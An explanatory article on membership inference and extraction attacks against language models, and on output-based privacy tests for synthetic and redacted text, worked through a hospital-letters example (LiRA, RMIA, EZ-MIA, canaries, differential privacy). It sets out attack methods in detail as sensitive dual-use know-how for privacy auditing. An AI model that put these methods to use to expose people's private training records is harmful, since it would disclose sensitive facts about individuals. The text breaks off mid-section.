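# Membership inference attacks and output-based privacy tests for language models, synthetic text and sanitised documents

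## What is released and what each test asks

A membership inference attack is a test used to guess whether a particular record, such as a letter or a medical note, was in a machine learning model's training data. Carlini, Chien and colleagues recount in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) that researchers first ran these "tracing" attacks on medical datasets and later applied the method to trained models, where it became the standard measure of training-data privacy. In an output-based privacy test, the tester searches text that somebody plans to publish for anything it reveals, such as a phone number or enough small facts to identify one patient.

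Demand for both kinds of test has grown because organisations want to share private text in altered form, often as synthetic text, which a model generates to resemble the originals. In *How to DP-fy Your Data*, Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025) call it a common and dangerous misconception that such text is inherently private. Generative models can memorise and repeat details of their training data.

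A hospital that holds 10,000 patient letters, one per patient, and wants outside researchers to learn from them could publish a fine-tuned language model (an existing model trained further on the letters), a corpus of synthetic letters, or the real letters with names and other identifying details removed. The release is whatever the hospital publishes. *Phantoms and Disclosures* (Amin, Das and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar hospital to explain why the choice is awkward. Researchers who study treatments and outcomes need the synthetic records to preserve the statistical relationships in the real ones, and those relationships are close to the signals that make the records sensitive.

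### Three routes from the letters to the release

In one kind of release, the hospital fine-tunes a model on the letters, and each letter slightly changes the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The hospital then either publishes the model or keeps it private and publishes new letters sampled from it.

The hospital can also use a model without changing its weights, by putting the letters in the model's context, which is the text the model reads while it answers a request. The hospital sends each letter to a model that a company has already trained, asks for a rewrite without names or copied sentences, and publishes the rewrites.

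In direct editing, software finds the identifying details in a text and blanks or replaces them, without needing a text generator. Ponomareva and colleagues describe tools that match fixed patterns, such as the format of a phone number, and tools that use a trained classifier to recognise names and addresses.

The hospital could combine these routes by redacting its letters and then fine-tuning a model on the redacted text, which Ponomareva and colleagues recommend as an extra layer of protection. Some methods fit the scheme badly. In "private evolution", a model generates candidate texts without access to the private records, and the data holder uses the records only to choose which candidates to keep.

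Only the weights route turns the letters into training data, which determines what a membership attack on a model can find out. Suppose the hospital has a commercial model rewrite 5,000 of its letters and leaves the other 5,000 unused. A membership attack on that model tests whether the company trained on a given letter. Assuming the company does not keep and reuse what its customers send, it trained on none of them, so the correct answer is "no" for all 10,000. A flawless attack would give that answer even for a letter whose published rewrite follows the patient's story almost line by line.

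Amin and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on public datasets. They had Google's Gemini 3 Flash rewrite a random half of each dataset, with instructions to avoid exact sentences and personal identifiers. Then, using only the rewrites, they measured how close in meaning each unusual original was to its nearest rewrite. For reader comments from the New York Times, an original from the rewritten half was closer to its nearest rewrite than one from the untouched half in 93% of random pairs. For a finance dataset the figure was 53%, where chance would give 50%, so rewriting does not always leak this much by this measure. An attack on Gemini's own training set could not have distinguished the halves, because the random split was unrelated to what Google trained on.

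Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *A False Sense of Privacy*, raise the same difficulty for sanitisation, which means changing private text before release so that it reveals less. They point out that membership attacks on models depend on access to the model that processed the original text, or on assumptions about it, and that some sanitisation methods allow neither. Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text*, likewise say that model attacks cannot be applied to synthesis methods that involve no training.

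Testing for membership makes sense on every route, provided the tester names the right dataset. For text that passes through a model's context, that dataset is the records somebody placed there. Kulkarni, Koskela and Zumot (2026) built attacks on this set in *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering*. They target remotely hosted services that retrieve stored examples and add them to a model's context. The attacker sends the opening portions of a text to judge whether the service holds it. The attacks can work even when the attacker has only a paraphrase of the text.

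For redacted letters, the relevant dataset is the set of letters the hospital edited. Membership in it is often poorly hidden, since each published letter still corresponds to one original and anyone with a copy of the original can look for its counterpart. Membership in a training set can also matter later, if a researcher trains a model on the released letters. Sarkar, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *De-identification is not always enough*, found that removing identifiers from real clinical notes does not protect them against a membership attack, and proposed a way to attack a model trained on synthetic notes.

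### What the tester sees and what the tester wants to know

*Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) describes its attacks by what the adversary has and what the adversary wants. The adversary has either the fine-tuned model or only a finite batch of text sampled from it, and wants either to guess whether a known text was in the training data or to reconstruct unknown text. If reconstruction also covers any private detail that a release reveals, these two distinctions give four kinds of test, and each has a working example.

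A tester who has the fine-tuned model can test for membership by comparing the probability it gives a letter with the probability the original model gave it. Mitchell and colleagues use the difference between the two log-probabilities as their score. To test for content, the tester can give the fine-tuned model the opening of a letter and see whether it produces the rest. In their version, the model receives 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) and must produce the next ten.

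An attacker can also infer membership without the model. In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) build a crude language model from the synthetic text by counting which words follow which, then check how probable the target record is under it. To test for leaked content, Amin and colleagues list the details that are rare in the private data, such as a phone number that only one person has, and search the release for them. They call a match a disclosure.

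| | Membership: did the hospital use this letter? | Content: what private detail comes out? |
|---|---|---|
| **The tester can query the model** | Compare the letter's probability before and after fine-tuning (Mitchell and colleagues) | Supply the start of a letter and see whether the model completes it (Mitchell and colleagues) |
| **The tester has only the released text** | Count word pairs in the synthetic text and compute the letter's probability from them (Meeus and colleagues) | Search the text for details that are rare in the letters (Amin and colleagues) |

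Comparisons between "attacking the model" and "auditing the output" usually change both what is released and what the test asks. If a membership attack succeeds against the hospital's model, while a search of its synthetic corpus finds no phone numbers, nobody can tell from these results whether releasing the corpus instead of the model is safer or whether the corpus merely faced an easier test.

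Changing one setting at a time is more informative. Meeus and colleagues tested only for membership and varied the attacker's access. They fine-tuned a model on sentences from film reviews, with artificial records planted among them. An attack using the model's probabilities ranked a planted record above one they had left out in 99.9% of random pairs. When the attack on the same model used only its synthetic text, the figure fell to 62%. Mitchell and colleagues held the access fixed and varied the goal. The planted records easiest to recognise as members were more random in their wording than those easiest to reconstruct, so a letter's exposure depends on the tester's goal, even against the same model.

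The two goals are related, though. Ponomareva and colleagues note that a membership attack has to recover only one bit, yes or no, while reconstruction usually has to recover more, and that anyone who can reconstruct a record can use it to guess membership. But an attacker may be sure that a letter was used and still be unable to extract any of its text. Revealing membership alone can be harmful. If all 10,000 letters came from an HIV clinic, knowing that a patient's letter was among them would disclose the diagnosis.

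### Scoring a membership attack

Before publishing anything, the hospital can run a trial in which it fine-tunes a model on 5,000 letters drawn at random and keeps the other 5,000 out. The letters it used are members and the rest are non-members. An attack gives every letter a score, and the hospital picks a threshold above which a letter counts as a suspected member.

If the attack flags 1,000 of the 5,000 members and 50 of the 5,000 non-members, its true positive rate is 20% and its false positive rate is 1%. Flagging letters at random would give equal rates, so a 1% false positive rate would come with a 1% true positive rate. Lowering the threshold catches more members but also wrongly flags more non-members.

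An attack with a false positive rate of 1% can still be wrong about most of the letters it flags, because outsiders may have many more non-members to sift through than the hospital does in its trial. Someone who ran the same attack on the 5,000 members and on 500,000 letters from other hospitals would flag 1,000 letters correctly and 5,000 wrongly. This is one reason researchers report the true positive rate at a fixed, low false positive rate. *ReCaLL* (2024), a paper on membership attacks against language models, uses a rate of 1%, while Carlini and colleagues argue for 0.1% or lower.

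The other usual score is the AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. It equals the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. The percentages of random pairs above use this meaning. Suppose two members score 0.9 and 0.4, and two non-members score 0.6 and 0.2. The member scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

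The AUC averages over everybody, so it can hide an attack that is reliable for only a few people. Carlini and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary attacks, scored by accuracy. The first is always right about a known 0.1% of people and guesses at random for the rest. The second is right 50.05% of the time about anyone. Over the hospital's 10,000 letters, the expected score is 5,005 correct for both. But whoever runs the first attack learns the truth about ten patients, while whoever runs the second learns almost nothing about anyone.

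The AUC behaves in the same way. If those ten letters are all members and get the ten highest scores, while every other score is random, the AUC is 0.501, which most readers would take as a sign that nothing leaked. If the threshold is then set so high that only one of the 5,000 non-members is flagged, about eleven members are flagged as well, the ten letters and roughly one more by chance. About eleven of the twelve flagged records are therefore members.

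An attack can also have good average accuracy without ever identifying a member with confidence. Carlini and colleagues tested a simple attack on an image classifier, labelling as members the examples that the model fitted best. The attack was right 60% of the time overall, but only because it recognised non-members well. Among the 1% of images where it was most confident of membership, it was right 48% of the time, which is worse than chance. Results on text show a milder form of this problem. In one comparison by Meeus and colleagues, two designs of planted record gave AUCs of 0.760 and 0.741, but at a false positive rate of 1% the attack identified 6.9% of members with the first design and 10.1% with the second.

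### Canaries and perplexity

Those planted records are canaries, artificial records that a tester adds to the private data to look for their traces later. The hospital could write 1,000 fictitious patient letters, toss a coin for each, and add the roughly 500 that land heads to the real letters before training. It then knows exactly which canaries are members. Because the patients do not exist, staff can read and repeat the canaries as often as they like without exposing anyone, an advantage that Mitchell and colleagues stress.

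Repetition also makes canaries an imperfect stand-in for patients. Meeus and colleagues inserted some of their canaries into the training data 16 times, whereas each patient in the example has one letter. Sun and colleagues object that canaries measure the exposure of sequences designed to be memorised, and prefer to test real records inserted once. Those who favour canaries reply that an audit should look for the worst case, which an ordinary letter seldom represents.

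One way to measure how unusual a canary is is by its perplexity, which reflects how surprising a text is to a language model. The model gives each word a probability based on the words before it, and perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities. If four successive words get probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, about 2.8. The model was roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely words each time. A stock phrase such as "thank you for referring this patient" would have a much lower perplexity than a remark that the patient keeps eleven tame herons. Meeus and colleagues used canaries with perplexities from about 31, close to ordinary prose, up to about 100,000, which corresponds to random tokens. Perplexity depends on both the text and the model. Fine-tuning a model on a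 letter tends to lower that letter's perplexity, and attacks on a model exploit this drop.

### Differential privacy and its epsilon

Canaries and attacks measure leakage after the fact. Differential privacy is a guarantee about the procedure that produces the release, and it holds whatever the letters contain. Let M be the procedure, with some randomness in it, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one record. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible releases,

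Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Adding or removing one letter can therefore change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. Ponomareva and colleagues suggest setting δ below one divided by the number of records, and their example formula gives a δ of about 0.00004 for 10,000 letters.

Suppose that, without the heron keeper's letter, a synthetic corpus would mention tame herons with a probability of 1%. With an epsilon of 1, adding the letter can raise that to about 2.7% at most. With an epsilon of 10, the permitted factor is about 22,000, so the formula allows the herons to appear with certainty. Ponomareva and colleagues class values up to 1 as strong protection, values up to 10 as reasonable and anything higher as weak or no formal protection, while conceding that a guarantee at 10 is "formally almost vacuous". They urge data holders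 in that range to run a privacy audit as well, an experiment that attacks the system to put a lower bound on how much it leaks. (What a given epsilon implies for an attacker's success is a separate calculation.)

The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. The hospital has one letter per patient, so a guarantee for each letter also covers each patient. If a patient had five letters and the guarantee covered each letter at an epsilon of 1, the epsilon for that patient could be as high as 5.

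Measured leakage within the bound can be very uneven across records. Sun and colleagues attacked synthetic corpora from differentially private generators and found that a tenth of the records accounted for roughly 40% of the remaining leakage. The records that leaked most differed from one release to the next, so the hospital could not just remove the risky letters beforehand.

If the hospital releases model weights, it can obtain a differential privacy guarantee by limiting each letter's effect on training and adding random noise. Ordinary redaction doesn't satisfy differential privacy for any finite ε. Removing a letter from the collection also removes its redacted copy from the release, so the probability that the copy appears falls from one to zero, and no finite factor e^ε can bound that change.

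## How membership attacks on a model work

Researchers usually define a membership attack through a game between a challenger, who trains a model, and an adversary, who tries to find out what went into it. Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, describe the standard version. With the hospital as challenger, it goes like this:

1. The hospital draws letters at random from a large pool and trains a model on them.
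2. It flips a fair coin. On heads it picks one of the training letters, and on tails it picks a letter from the same pool that it left out.
3. It gives the adversary that letter and access to the model, and keeps the result of the coin flip secret.
4. The adversary computes a score for the letter and answers "member" if the score reaches a threshold.

Repeating the game many times gives the attack's true and false positive rates. In a common variant, the hospital flips the coin before training to decide whether to include a particular letter. In both versions, chance alone determines which letters are members, so an adversary can do better than guessing only by using the model.

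### Why easy text looks like training text

The simplest score is the model's loss on the letter, which is the logarithm of the letter's perplexity. Training on a letter lowers its loss, so the attacker flags letters with low loss. But some letters are naturally more predictable than others, and these differences affect loss far more than a little training can.

Suppose the hospital's fine-tuned model gives the words of a routine appointment reminder a geometric mean probability of 0.50, although the reminder was not in the training data. The letter about the eleven tame herons was, and training raised the geometric mean probability of its words from 0.05 to 0.08. The loss is then 0.69 for the reminder and 2.53 for the letter, so any threshold that flags the letter as training data also flags the reminder.

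Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured how well the loss distinguishes training documents from unseen ones when both are similarly predictable. They used OLMo 2 1B, a one-billion-parameter model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its training data and the order in which it was used. They repeated the last 50-billion-token stage of the model's base training with new documents added. They had paired these documents with others of similar source, length and difficulty, and randomly chosen which one from each pair to add. Across 4,832 pairs in which the model trained on the chosen document once, the loss had an AUC of 0.519, barely above chance.

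Other scores adjust the loss without using a second model. Min-K% averages the loss over only the least probable tokens, and the zlib score adjusts for how well a compression program shrinks the text. Neither did better than 0.527 in the same experiment.

A second model helps more, because it can show how probable the letter would have been anyway. If the hospital fine-tuned a public model, the attacker can download the original and compute

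score(x) = log p_target(x) − log p_reference(x),

averaged per token. The heron letter scores log(0.08/0.05), or about 0.47. If the original model also gave the reminder 0.50, the reminder scores zero, and a threshold between the two now separates them. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) describes the same change in the wider literature, from one global threshold for everybody's loss to thresholds calibrated for each record, which made attacks much stronger.

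The reference model should be as close as possible to the target model trained without the record. Banaei and colleagues had an unusually good reference in the institute's own run, which used the same data in the same order except where they had inserted documents. Using it raised the AUC from 0.519 to 0.767. A run with the same data in another order gave 0.745. The public checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from just before the 50-billion-token stage gave only 0.603, because the difference between it and the target includes everything else the target learned in that stage, which can easily obscure one document's contribution.

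### LiRA and RMIA

One reference model shows what a typical probability for the letter would be, but not how much that probability varies from one training run to the next. The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues developed, estimates the variation by training many reference models. Each trains on a random half of a pool of similar letters, so about half of the models have the target letter in their training data. The attacker records every model's loss on the letter, then fits one bell curve to the losses of models trained with it and another to the losses of models trained without it. The score is the ratio of the two curves' heights at the target model's loss:

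LiRA(x) = p_in(loss) / p_out(loss).

Suppose the heron letter's loss averages 2.5 in models trained with it and 3.0 in models trained without it, with a standard deviation of 0.25 in both groups. A target model with a loss of 2.5 is at the peak of the first curve and two standard deviations from the peak of the second. The ratio of the first curve's height to the second's at that loss is e², about 7.4, which favours membership. For the appointment reminder, the two curves nearly coincide, so the ratio stays near 1 however low the loss is.

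Carlini and colleagues found LiRA ten times as powerful as earlier attacks at low false positive rates, but it requires training tens or hundreds of models. An "offline" version uses less computation. It trains only models without the letter and checks how unusual the target model's loss on the letter would be among theirs.

Zarifzadeh and colleagues designed their own attack, RMIA, to work with as few as one or two reference models. It begins with the ratio of the letter's probability under the target model to its average probability under the reference models:

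α(x) = p_target(x) / average p_reference(x).

RMIA then computes the same ratio for other letters z from the population, which the target model did not train on. The final score is the share of those letters for which α(x)/α(z) is at least γ, a margin the attacker chooses.

Here is one RMIA score with invented numbers. Two reference models trained with the heron letter give its words typical probabilities of 0.08 and 0.07, and two trained without it give 0.05 and 0.04. The average is 0.06. The target model gives 0.08, so the ratio is 1.33. The attacker also has five comparison letters:

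| Letter | Target model | Reference average | Ratio α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron letter | 0.08 | 0.06 | 1.33 |
| Comparison A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Comparison B | 0.22 | 0.20 | 1.10 |
| Comparison C | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Comparison D | 0.12 | 0.10 | 1.20 |
| Comparison E | 0.15 | 0.10 | 1.50 |

With γ set to 1, the heron letter's RMIA score is 0.8 because its ratio is higher than those of four of the five outside letters. With γ at 1.2, its ratio must be a fifth higher than another letter's to count, which is true only for A, B and C, so the score falls to 0.6. The comparison is useful because training on hospital letters makes all hospital prose somewhat more probable. Letter E reached a ratio of 1.50 without being in the training data, so the heron letter's 1.33 is not strong evidence that the model was trained on it.

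When γ is 1, the expected false positive rate is one minus the threshold. If the attacker calls the heron letter a member at a threshold of 0.8, the expected rate is therefore 20%. For a rate of 1%, the letter would have to beat 99% of the comparison letters, so the attacker needs at least a hundred of them, and many more for lower rates.

Whether RMIA or LiRA is the better attack depends on how many reference models the attacker uses. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, compared the two on a model with 140 million parameters. With four reference models, RMIA had an AUC of 0.643 and LiRA 0.594. With 64, LiRA had an AUC of 0.678 and RMIA 0.658.

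### What attacks achieve on pretraining data

Pretraining is the first and largest part of a language model's training, on huge collections of mostly web text. Attacks on pretraining data had often done little better than chance, and it was unclear whether the attacks were too weak or the models retained too little about each text. Hayes and colleagues tried to settle this by running LiRA, a strong attack, with 128 reference models. They trained more than 4,000 models built like GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. Each model trained on a random half of a pool of web text.

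LiRA worked, though not very well. When the models went through their data once, with about 20 training tokens per parameter, the AUC stayed below 0.7 at every size. It was highest at 85 million parameters (0.699) and much lower at 489 million (0.547) and 1 billion (0.553). Larger models did leak more when the amount of data stayed fixed, so the lack of a trend with size partly reflects the extra data the larger models received. Repeating the data had a clearer effect. Over ten passes, the AUC for a 140-million-parameter model rose from 0.573 to 0.797.

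These AUCs are averages over very unstable results for individual records. For many records, LiRA's chance of identifying a member was close to one half and changed with the random seed that set the order of the training data.

Results were similar in the OLMo 2 experiment, which used a newer model and a real training recipe. Even with the nearly perfect reference model, the attack recognised only 3.8% of documents at a false positive rate of 1%. Dividing each document's score by an estimate of its noise raised this to 8.8%. Short, formulaic texts were much easier to recognise. When Banaei and colleagues set a separate threshold for each source, the plain ratio recognised 52% of posts from the question-and-answer network StackExchange but only 5.5% of scientific papers.

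Papers that the model trained on more often were also easier to recognise. The attack identified 6% of papers after one exposure, 14% after two, 41% after four and 79% after eight. (The later figures are rough, since there were only about a hundred pairs at each level.)

Much of the trace fades during training. Documents inserted early in the stage kept at most 21% of the initial rise in their probability by the end. The later training that turns the model into a chat assistant left 89% of the average remaining effect intact, although the AUC fell from 0.767 to 0.697.

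Weak evidence from single documents adds up when the test covers a whole collection. Banaei and colleagues calculated that 13 matched pairs would be enough to detect training on a set of documents 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. With the public checkpoint as reference, the number rises to 87. A hospital can therefore test whether a company trained on its archive more reliably than a patient can test for one letter, provided the hospital has comparable letters that the company could not have used.

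*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 attacks on OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters. None of the attacks used a reference model as good as LiRA's, and the best averaged an AUC of 0.68. The attacks worked much better on curated maths problems. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, five of the better attacks averaged 0.97 on the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and 0.99 on its successor, OLMo 3. Ordinary web pages about mathematics were far harder to recognise, and the number of copies in the training data did not explain the difference.

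The average of 0.68 looks inconsistent with the near-chance results for loss-based scores in the coin-flip experiment. This may be partly because Shi and colleagues matched members and non-members on text quality, date and vocabulary where they could, but not on difficulty. Some of their attacks' success could come from members that would have been easier to predict even if the model had not trained on them.

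### Why fine-tuning data is more exposed

A model that a hospital fine-tunes on 5,000 letters is much easier to attack. The dataset is small, and the model usually trains on it several times. Fine-tuning also tends to come last, so little later training weakens the traces of the letters. If the hospital started from a public model, the attacker can use that model as a reference that differs from the target only by the fine-tuning.

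In *JUMP*, Jun and No (2026) attacked fine-tuned diffusion language models, which fill in masked words in parallel instead of writing from left to right. Their attack's average AUCs on two models were 0.609 and 0.638 without the original checkpoint as a reference, and 0.902 and 0.942 with it.

The strongest results on ordinary language models come from EZ-MIA, which Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) present in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*. The attack needs no training, only one pass through the fine-tuned model and one through the original. Its main idea is that most of the evidence of membership is in the tokens that the fine-tuned model still gets wrong.

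If the model gives the correct next token a probability p, a training step raises that token's raw score in proportion to 1 − p. The push is therefore 18 times as large for a token with a probability of 0.10 as for one with a probability of 0.95. The scores of tokens the model already predicts well hardly change, whether or not the text is a member. In a test on encyclopedia text, fine-tuning improved the rank of the correct token at 69% of wrongly predicted positions in members and 52% in non-members. At correctly predicted positions, the gap was only four percentage points.

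EZ-MIA uses only the positions where the fine-tuned model's top prediction is wrong. It divides the sum of the increases in the correct token's log-probability since fine-tuning by the sum of the decreases. If the log-probabilities at three such positions change by +0.6, +0.3 and −0.3, the score is 0.9/0.3, or 3. Using a ratio keeps texts with large changes in both directions from scoring highly just because they are hard to predict.

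Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 for three passes on 10,000 128-token stretches of news text, then tested how well the EZ-MIA attack could distinguish them from 10,000 others. At a false positive rate of 1%, EZ-MIA identified 82.6% of members, compared with 14.7% for the average log-likelihood ratio against the original model and 5.5% for the plain loss. An audit of this model that used only the loss would have badly underestimated the leak.

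The method of fine-tuning mattered even more than the size of the model. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights. LoRA, a cheaper method, freezes them and trains a small number of additional ones. On the same news data, EZ-MIA's true positive rates at a false positive rate of 1% were:

| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion) | 98.6% | 7.7% |
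| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 99.0% | 17.6% |

Treating LoRA as a privacy safeguard on this evidence would be risky. Ilić and colleagues tried only one LoRA configuration, at the same learning rate as full fine-tuning, and part of the gap may be because the LoRA models learned less from the data. Results on newer models also varied a lot. With LoRA, the attack identified 6.5% of the biomedical texts used to fine-tune Qwen3-14B, but 46.4% of those used for an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. On a smaller Qwen model, raising the number of training texts from 10,000 to 250,000 weakened the attack, lowering its AUC from 0.870 to 0.724.

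### Non-members that spoil the test

All these figures depend on the assumption that members and non-members differ only in membership. This is hard to arrange outside a controlled experiment, because the tester usually has to find non-members after the model has been trained.

One solution is to use text written after the model's training data ends, but this text then differs in topic from the older text. The WikiMIA benchmark, for example, compares Wikipedia articles from before 2017 with articles from after 2023. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recounts that a classifier that only counted words, with no access to any language model, recognised 94.7% of the "members" at a false positive rate of 5%, far better than the best attack WikiMIA's creators had proposed.

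Removing non-members that overlap with the training data can introduce a new bias, because the tester filters only one group. Wang and colleagues cite a word-counting classifier that reached an AUC of 0.86 on some data filtered this way. Shi and colleagues also filtered their non-members for overlap, but checked that word counts could not separate the groups. That check rules out differences in vocabulary but not in phrasing.

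Wang and colleagues propose a cleaner split for models with public training records. Developers shuffle the data before training, so a tester can take a checkpoint saved partway through and treat the texts before that point as members and the texts after it as non-members. When they split the Pythia data this way, word counts gave an AUC of 0.505. None of the six published attacks they tried did significantly better than chance on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Their sample was too small to detect an effect as small as the 0.519 on OLMo 2, but the results rule out the high scores that date-based benchmarks had suggested.

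Differences in subject can cause errors even when an attack uses an excellent reference model. In the OLMo 2 experiment, most of the inserted text came from scientific papers, and papers that the model had never trained on also became more probable. This general rise was larger than the extra rise from being a member. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 of these unused papers with unused StackExchange posts, the test wrongly classified the papers as members in more than 99.9% of trials. The hospital would make the same mistake if it trained a model mostly on cardiology and then compared cardiology letters with dermatology letters, and testing more letters would make it more confident in the wrong answer.

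Using machine-written text as the non-members can make a test of an attack misleading, even though text generated after a model was trained cannot have been in its training data. Naseh and Mireshghallah (2025), in *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations*, tested this on GPT-Neo 2.7B. They kept the same human-written members and replaced the human-written non-members with continuations generated by Llama 3.1. On Wikipedia text, the AUC of the loss attack fell from 0.66 to 0.20. An AUC that far below 0.5 means that the attack usually ranked the machine-written text as more likely to be training data than the real training data.

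This happens because language models give high probability to text written by language models, and a loss attack treats high probability as a sign of membership. The text can come from a model other than the one under attack. Text from GPT-3.5 also lowered the AUC to 0.39, below one half.

Naseh and Mireshghallah treat the zlib score as an exception because its AUC stayed above 0.5. With the same Wikipedia members, however, its AUC rose from 0.62 with human-written non-members to 0.96 with non-members from Llama 2, a jump large enough to suggest that zlib was also detecting machine-written text, but with the opposite effect on AUC. A hospital that used synthetic letters as its non-members could therefore get a reassuring or an alarming result, depending on the score it chose. Machine-written canaries avoid this problem if a coin flip decides which of them go into training, because members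 and non-members then come from the same writer.

### How many accusations are right

Even with a valid test, most accusations can be wrong when members are rare, as in the earlier example with 500,000 letters from other hospitals. If a share π of the candidates are members, the proportion of flagged records that really are members (the precision) is

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR),

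where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Take an attack with a true positive rate of 8% at a false positive rate of 1%, about what Banaei and colleagues achieved on OLMo 2 with the separately trained reference model. Among 10,000 candidates, of whom one in a hundred is a member, it flags 8 of the 100 members and 99 of the 9,900 non-members. Only about 7% of its accusations are right.

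This also affects stronger attacks. EZ-MIA recognises 82.6% of members on the fully fine-tuned GPT-2, but its precision would be about 45% with the same candidates. A stricter threshold raises precision. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack recognises only 33.1% of members, but about 77% of its positive results would be correct.

An attacker also has to choose the threshold without knowing which records are members, but most evaluations set it using the target model's scores on records whose membership the tester knows. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues (2026) instead set thresholds from the reference models alone. They also trained the target models with standard precautions against overfitting, such as varying the training images and randomly switching off parts of the network. Their target models classified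 images and shopping records, so the exact numbers do not carry over to language models.

The precautions alone weakened LiRA considerably. On one image dataset, its true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1% fell from 10.3% to 2.7%, and to 0.5% when the model also started from pretrained weights. The model's accuracy on new images rose slightly in the first case and by more than three percentage points in the second.

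Pretrained weights helped protect the image models, whereas fully fine-tuned language models leaked heavily. These results are compatible because the image models had similar losses on training and test data. An image classifier also gives the attacker only one prediction per image, while a language model gives a probability for every token of a letter.

The borrowed thresholds also produced more false positives than intended. Jebreel and colleagues aimed for a rate of 0.001%, but with the precautions in place the actual rate on that dataset averaged 0.033%. Assuming 1% of candidates were members, precision averaged about 67% but varied widely between target models. It had been 100% with thresholds taken from the target model itself.

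Repeating the whole procedure with new random seeds also changed which records LiRA flagged at the strictest thresholds. The ranking of records by score was steadier, although the very top of the list still changed between runs. To find out which letters need extra protection, the hospital should therefore average the scores over several runs.

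## Why membership and extraction single out different records

In an extraction test, the tester holds back part of a record and checks whether the model produces it. The usual form is discoverable extraction. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) defines it for a training text split into a prefix and a suffix, often of 50 tokens each. The text counts as extractable if the model, given the prefix, continues with exactly the suffix.

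Most testers use greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most probable next token, so they need only one attempt. This can miss text that the model often produces under other settings. In an example from the same paper, Pythia 12B predicted the first 36 tokens of a suffix correctly but ranked the next correct token second. Greedy decoding took the wrong token and never returned to the original text. When the model drew each token at random from its 40 most probable, it had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole suffix.

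The probabilistic version therefore starts from q, the probability that a single attempt produces the suffix. All of n independent attempts fail with probability (1 − q)^n, so

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − q)^n.

A text is (n, p)-discoverably extractable if this probability is at least p, which requires

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q).

If q is 0.001, a thousand attempts have a 63% chance of producing the suffix at least once. For a 90% chance, the attacker needs log(0.1)/log(0.999), or about 2,300 attempts. The tester can calculate q without sampling by multiplying the probabilities that one pass through the model gives for the suffix's tokens. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses the same formula for models that don't generate text from left to right, taking each token's probability at the step that recovers it.

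A q of 0.001 is high for 50 tokens, because it requires a geometric mean probability of 0.87 per token. But the formula counts a success even if the attacker cannot tell which of the 2,300 outputs is the real one. This matters little for a phone number or a credit card number, which the attacker can check by other means, but much more for a paragraph about somebody's symptoms.

### A large change and a large probability

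Suppose the hospital tests the last 50 tokens of two letters, a vaccination notice in standard wording and a rambling letter from a retired organ tuner. For each letter, the hospital compares a model whose training data included the letter with a model trained on everything else.

| | Vaccination notice | Organ tuner's letter |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the ending without training on the letter | 0.29 | 10⁻⁶⁰ |
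| Probability with training on it | 0.30 | 10⁻⁴⁰ |
| Factor by which training raised it | 1.03 | 10²⁰ |
| Attempts for a 90% chance of generating it | 7 | 2.3 × 10⁴⁰ |

Anyone with the start of the notice can probably generate the rest within seven attempts, whether or not the model was trained on it. Its membership is nearly undetectable because retraining the model on the same data in a different order could easily change the probability by more than 0.01.

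The model will never output the organ tuner's ending, but anyone who has the letter and a good reference model can easily tell that the ending was in the training data. A factor of 10²⁰ over 50 tokens means only that the typical token's probability rose from about 0.06 to 0.16.

Membership attacks measure a change caused by training, while extraction measures the probability the model assigns to a text after training. Zhang and colleagues (2023) formalised the change as counterfactual memorisation, which is the average performance of models trained on a text, measured on that text, minus the average for models not trained on it. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates this definition.

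Which record changed more depends on whether performance is measured as probability or log-probability. The notice's probability changed by 0.01 and that of the organ tuner's ending by a negligible 10⁻⁴⁰. In natural logarithms, the changes are 0.03 and 46. Membership attacks generally use log-probabilities or ratios, so they pick out the organ tuner's record.

### The two tests on real models

Hayes and colleagues tested the same texts for both membership and extraction in their large study of LiRA, the attack that compares a model with many reference models. They used a 140-million-parameter model trained for one pass over about 7 million web texts, and selected the 1,000 texts with the highest LiRA scores, of which 713 were members. For each text, they then computed the probability that the model would produce the next 50 tokens when given the first 50.

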